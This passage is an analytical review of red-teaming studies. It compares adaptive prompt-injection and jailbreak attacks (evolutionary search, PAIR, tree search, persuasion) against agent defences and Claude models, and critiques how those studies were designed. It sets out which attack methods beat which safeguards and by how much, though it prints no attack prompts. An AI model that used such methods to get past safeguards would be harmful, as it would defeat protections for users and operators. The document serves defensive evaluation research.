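No human contestants attacked either defence. However, Scale AI's 2024 study tested Circuit Breakers under the name RR, and its human testers did far better than the automated attacks. The trained attacker's later result suggests that their lead was so large partly because those automated attacks were weak. It doesn't show that the trained attacker would beat people, because the two studies set different limits on the attackers and judged success differently.

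The low success rates for weaker attacks come from the papers that introduced these two defences. Nasr and colleagues don't report their own fixed-template test of either defence. Their harmful-request results are therefore good evidence that both defences fail, but can't show how much of the increase in success rate came from adaptation.

### Ten defences against prompt injection

The other ten defences deal with prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues did run both a single fixed template and a search on these same targets. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain hidden instructions. The template comes with the benchmark. The table gives some of the results.

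| Target | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

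MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. PIGuard is a classifier that screens incoming material, and Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text for the agent.

The fixed template failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who used only the template would have concluded that the model needed no protection, and would have needed the search to tell a useful defence from a useless one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences like Spotlighting, which only change the prompt, add no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search still succeeded 99% of the time. But on GPT-5 Mini the success rate fell from 75% to 47%, too large a drop to be chance in 80 scenarios.

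The search also got many more attempts than the template, with up to 800 prompts per scenario instead of one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, half of the successful searches needed 13 queries or fewer. The attacker wrote eight candidates at a time, so if each candidate counts as one query, it had results from at most one earlier batch when it succeeded in these searches. Writing several prompts for the particular scenario was probably enough in many of these cases. Against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the median was 110 queries, or about 14 batches, so feedback had far more opportunity to help.

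Some defences make the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks will also fail to carry out some of the attacker's instructions, so PIGuard's 71% may partly reflect a less capable agent.

The remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, faced only the trained attacker, on other benchmarks. The attacker succeeded in every case it tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it had to avoid detection and make the model do a different task from the user's, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defence.

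### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether it had a defence. The evolutionary search attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. Each scenario had at least one successful contestant, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries.

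These figures compare the best result from a crowd of up to 500 people with a single run of an algorithm. A crowd that large can succeed almost every time even if each person rarely does. Three independent runs would raise the algorithm's success rate to 97% if all 29 scenarios were equally difficult for it, but further runs wouldn't help if it had no chance in the nine scenarios where it failed.

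The gap is smaller when the search is compared with one person at a time. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People who attempt every scenario are probably among the keenest contestants, and they didn't spend the same effort on each one. The search also had an advantage when it attacked a filter, because it received the filter's confidence score.

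The crowd's 100% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether anyone can break a target, and the search would have missed nine weaknesses. But that figure is poor evidence that people are better attackers than algorithms. A fairer test would use a fixed number of people and the same number of search runs, with equal numbers of queries for both in every scenario.

### Higher success rates with a defence

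For five of the defences, contestants attacked the same tasks on six models, with and without the defence. Puzzlingly, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence in 17 of these 30 comparisons. The share fell in ten and stayed the same in three. With Prompt Guard, for example, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% on Grok 4.

A filter such as Prompt Guard can only block material. If contestants had sent the same submissions to both versions, the filter should not have increased the number of successes, apart from chance, so the submissions must have differed. Nasr and colleagues don't explain the rises, but the competition's rules suggest some possible explanations. A contestant who found a working prompt on one version could reuse it on the other and succeed immediately. There was also a prize for the shortest successful prompt, which gave contestants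 a reason to trim prompts that already worked, and each trimmed version that still worked would raise the rate.

The success rate per submission therefore can't show whether these defences helped. Testers could find out by running every submission on both versions of the agent. That would measure the defence's effect on a fixed set of attacks, although it wouldn't show what contestants would have tried if they had faced only the defended version.

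MELON is the exception among the five defences. It reduced the success rate in five of six comparisons, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, but contestants still found 69 successful injections against it.

### Defences that did well in their designers' tests

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much better results for RETA, a defence they designed. Before each action, an agent with RETA reasons about whether the action follows from the user's task. To train the agent, they first trained an attacker model to write injections, with an extra reward for strategies unlike those it had already found. They then trained the agent on the successful injections, rewarding it for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and giving sound reasons.

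RETA was tested against six adaptive attack methods in 40 AgentDojo scenarios on each of two small open models. The average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B (seven of 240 searches) and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B (nine of 240). The most successful attack on Qwen, a version of the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded in three of the 40 scenarios.

Other researchers designed most of these attacks, but RETA's designers ran them, and there are signs that the attacks were too weak to be a demanding test of a defence. Without any defence, they succeeded in an average of only 32.1% of scenarios on Qwen and 14.2% on Llama. For each model, He and colleagues had picked 40 scenarios from those in which at least one of six simple fixed templates already worked. Together, the templates could therefore break all 40, while the best adaptive attack broke 23 on Qwen and 14 on Llama.

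Both research groups also attacked MetaSecAlign. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time for Nasr and colleagues, but only 25% on Qwen and 20% on Llama for He and colleagues. He and colleagues allowed 200 queries instead of 800, but this can't explain much of the difference, since half of Nasr and colleagues' successes took 37 queries or fewer. The models and scenarios differed too, but a weaker attacker model is a plausible cause. At least four of the six attacks on RETA used attacker models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

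The attacker may also have known too little about RETA. In their threat model, He et al. assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but their description of the target for the evolutionary search covers only what the attacker can observe and leaves out the reasoning step. In the earlier test of MELON, an attacker with full details of the defence failed much less often.

RETA may still be an improvement. Under the same attacks on Qwen, the average success rate was 12.5% against MetaSecAlign and 2.92% against RETA. On Llama the two were nearly equal, with 12 successes against MetaSecAlign and 9 against RETA. A success rate below 4% would be stronger evidence if an outside group had tried to break RETA with a strong attacker model and full knowledge of its design.

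He and colleagues also measured how older defences fare against adaptive attacks. The highest success rate against each defence rose by an average of 20.1 percentage points on Qwen and 11.5 on Llama. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 scenarios and the adaptive attacks on the 40 scenarios chosen for being vulnerable. Success rates would probably have been higher on those 40 even with the same attacks, so the rises overstate the effect of adaptation.

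Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tested their own defence in a similar way. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads the text. The researchers first tried four fixed templates and counted a success if any of them worked. With GPT-4.1 running both the agent and the defence, PromptArmor cut the success rate from 54.5% to zero. They then used a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters templates, selecting more often the versions that succeed most. Its five best templates against PromptArmor had a combined success rate of 0.34%.

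The fuzzer does work on an easier target. When Shi and colleagues ran it on the agent without PromptArmor, its five best templates succeeded 70.5% of the time. The five it found while attacking PromptArmor succeeded only 37% of the time, even after the researchers removed the defence. The fuzzer may have stopped improving because it had so few successes to learn from. It also had to find templates that worked across many scenarios, while the evolutionary search could write a different injection for each. Nasr and colleagues cite PromptArmor's evaluation as one of those that typically use general-purpose attacks instead of attacks designed for the defence.

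Designers sometimes report that their own defence doesn't stop adaptive attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google uses such classifiers in its products because they need little compute and catch many ordinary misuse attempts, but the researchers state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. This is more convincing than a low attack success rate reported by a defence's designers, because the researchers had no incentive to exaggerate the weakness of their own work.

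### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares several methods on much newer models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The success rates below include only replies that Franco's panel of judges confirmed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
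| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR, on part of the list | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static transformations apply a fixed rule to each request. Some encode it, some split it into pieces, and others place it in a standard role-play or an encyclopedia article. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model reframes the request in a single attempt.

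The percentages for static transformations count attempts differently from the others. Franco sent six transformed versions of each request and counted each version as an attempt, but counted a whole tree search as one attempt, however many prompts it sent. Against Opus 4.8, the transformations succeeded 80 times. If each success came from a different request, the transformations worked on 1.0% of the requests, and the ratio of the tree search's success rate to theirs falls from about 50 to about eight. On Fable 5, the same adjustment reduces the ratio from about 140 to 23. These differences are still large, and they would be larger if some requests succeeded under more than one transformation.

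PAIR's results are harder to use because Franco ran it on only 38 of the 55 types of request for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the test. He calls the 4.70% success rate for Fable 5 a lower bound, but that is true only of the 177 successes behind it. More testing could have raised or lowered the rate, because the untested types might have been easier or harder than the tested ones.

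The best attack also depends on the type of request. For cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time and tree search 11.4%. For child-safety requests to the same model, tree search succeeded 18.6% of the time and persuasion 2.9%. For criminal and economic requests to Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded 15.7% of the time and tree search 11.3%. A tester who ran only the attack with the best overall average would have missed some of the models' weakest points.

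Franco worked alone and used HackAgent, a tool from the laboratory he heads at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He is independent of Anthropic, but a study that finds many weaknesses is also good publicity for the tool. HackAgent is open source, so another group could repeat part of the study to check the results.

### Prompts that got no answer

Many attempts got an empty reply. Across persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. An empty reply can't contain harmful help, so unanswered attempts lower the attack success rate. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the answered attempts.

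| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under tree search, while the differences under persuasion remain large. Franco concludes that the models resist search about equally well once they answer, but differ in their resistance to persuasion.

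Whether to leave out the empty replies depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose one of the publisher's chatbots discusses all 100 novels and reveals ten endings. Another returns empty replies about 50 of the novels and reveals five endings among the rest. Both reveal the endings of 10% of the novels they discuss, but readers learn half as many endings from the second. The publisher should count every attempt to estimate what an attacker can obtain. The rate for answered attempts is more useful to a developer who wants to know how well the model's own refusals work once a prompt gets past any earlier block.

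Even for that purpose, the comparison isn't quite fair, because each model answered a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous requests unanswered, in which case its rate comes from a milder set than Opus 4.8's. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models answered. Tree search is even harder to compare, because one search sends many prompts and the paper doesn't define which of them the model must reply to for the attempt to count as answered.

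Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but he reached the models through an outside service, and a failed connection could also produce an empty reply. A test report should separate written refusals, filter blocks and technical errors, and testers should resend any prompt that failed for a technical reason.

A model that often doesn't respond may also be less useful, as with PIGuard. Franco sent only harmful requests, so we can't tell from his results whether Fable 5 also leaves harmless ones unanswered. Adding harmless requests with similar wording would show how much usefulness the model loses in exchange for its lower attack success rate.

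### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and with a newer attacker. Those two models faced a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed, while Fable 5.1 faced a similarly altered Qwen3.8-27B. Tree search also used a different model to score replies during the search. Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, which could be due to a weaker target, a better attacker or both.

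Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole rise. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A better attacker should have raised the success rates of persuasion and tree search by similar amounts, but persuasion's rose far more. And tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, when a better attacker shouldn't have lowered it.

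The argument about similar rises is weak. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its one prompt, while tree search can discard a bad prompt and try others, so an attacker that writes better could easily help persuasion more. The fall on child-safety requests does show that the target changed on those requests, but Fable 5.1 could have stayed much the same elsewhere. Franco claims only that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, not by how much. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle both questions, but he acknowledges that he hasn't done this.

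Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem. Persuasion succeeded about seven times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.

### Feedback or wording?

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones "decisively". This is true of the attacks he ran, but the adaptive and static attacks also differed in other ways.

| Attack | What produces the wording | Prompts per request | Use of the target's replies |
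|---|---|---|---|
| Static transformations | Fixed rules | Six | None |
| Persuasion | An attacker model | One | None |
| PAIR | An attacker model | Up to 96 | After each stream's first prompt |
| Tree search | An attacker model | Up to 24, from a single starting point | Between its three steps |

The transformations mostly disguise the form of a request, while an attacker model can invent a believable reason for making it. If believable reasons get these models to answer, an attacker model will do better than the transformations even if it never sees a reply. The persuasion results support this explanation. With one prompt per request, persuasion succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, about three times the highest possible rate for all six transformations combined.

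On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 7.6% of requests and tree search on 8.75%, but persuasion used a small fraction of the prompts. If Franco had sent three independent reframings of each request, persuasion's success rate would have been between 7.6%, if the same requests succeeded every time, and 21%, if every request were equally difficult. Tree search's rate is near the bottom of that range, so repeated reframing without any feedback might have beaten it.

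The paper nevertheless groups persuasion with the feedback-driven attacks and reports that together they account for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. PAIR and tree search alone account for 76% and 92%. On Fable 5.1, where only two attacks ran, persuasion produced 47% of the jailbreaks.

Tree search's results also cast doubt on the importance of feedback. The first of its three steps produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, slightly more than half each time. In the published version of TAP, the attacker writes its first prompts from the base request alone, before the target has replied. Franco doesn't say whether HackAgent does the same. If it does, more than half of the successes came without feedback from the target.

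The later successes aren't all due to feedback either. With one starting point, the search sends up to three prompts in its first step and up to 21 in the next two, so some of the later prompts would have succeeded even if the attacker had ignored every reply. Feedback can explain at most about half of the successes, and perhaps far fewer.

These counts give 477 confirmed successes for Fable 5 and 670 for Fable 5.1, but the main results list 393 and 685. Franco had previously used a panel of three judges, so the counts for each step may be left over from an earlier round of judging, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its conclusion also says Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts under the strongest attack, while the main results imply 91.5%. The finding that successes came early probably still holds, since it appears for both models, but the exact share of early successes is uncertain.

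If the counts are roughly right, the first step of tree search succeeded on 3.2% of requests against Fable 5, more than seven times persuasion's rate. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion did better, succeeding on 7.6% of requests compared with 4.7% for the first step. Neither used feedback, so changing the attacker's instructions and the number of drafts can evidently matter as much as letting the attacker adapt.

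### An experiment that would isolate feedback

To measure the effect of feedback, a tester would keep the target, attacker model, instructions, requests, judge and number of prompts the same, and change only what the attacker sees between prompts.

| Group | What the attacker sees before writing the next prompt |
|---|---|
| Independent drafts | The base request |
| Drafts with history | The base request and its own earlier prompts |
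| Drafts with replies | The base request, its own earlier prompts and the target's replies |

Attackers that can see their earlier prompts may do better simply because they avoid repeating themselves. The difference between the independent drafts and the drafts with history would measure this benefit, and the difference between the drafts with history and those with replies would measure the effect of feedback.

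All three groups should start with the same prompt and the same reply to it, so that first-attempt successes don't affect the comparison. The tester could add a fourth group, in which the attacker sees replies to some other request. If this group did as well as the one with the real replies, the attacker would be gaining nothing from what the target wrote.

Franco's list is long enough for such an experiment. Suppose the attacker with replies succeeds on 2% of requests where the attacker with only its own history fails, and the reverse happens on 1%. The difference is one percentage point. With 7,826 requests, the paired calculation gives a standard error of

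√[(0.02 + 0.01 − 0.01²) / 7,826] ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. With 100 requests, the same difference would be lost in a standard error of 1.7 points.

Two of the studies described earlier come close to this design. Wallace and colleagues found that sequential attempts, which use feedback, did better than independent ones, but they tested this on direct prompt injection. Hu and colleagues tested harmful requests. Their learning attacker beat plain resampling, but PAIR and TAP, which also use the target's replies, did far worse than resampling. Whether feedback helps therefore depends on how well the algorithm uses it.
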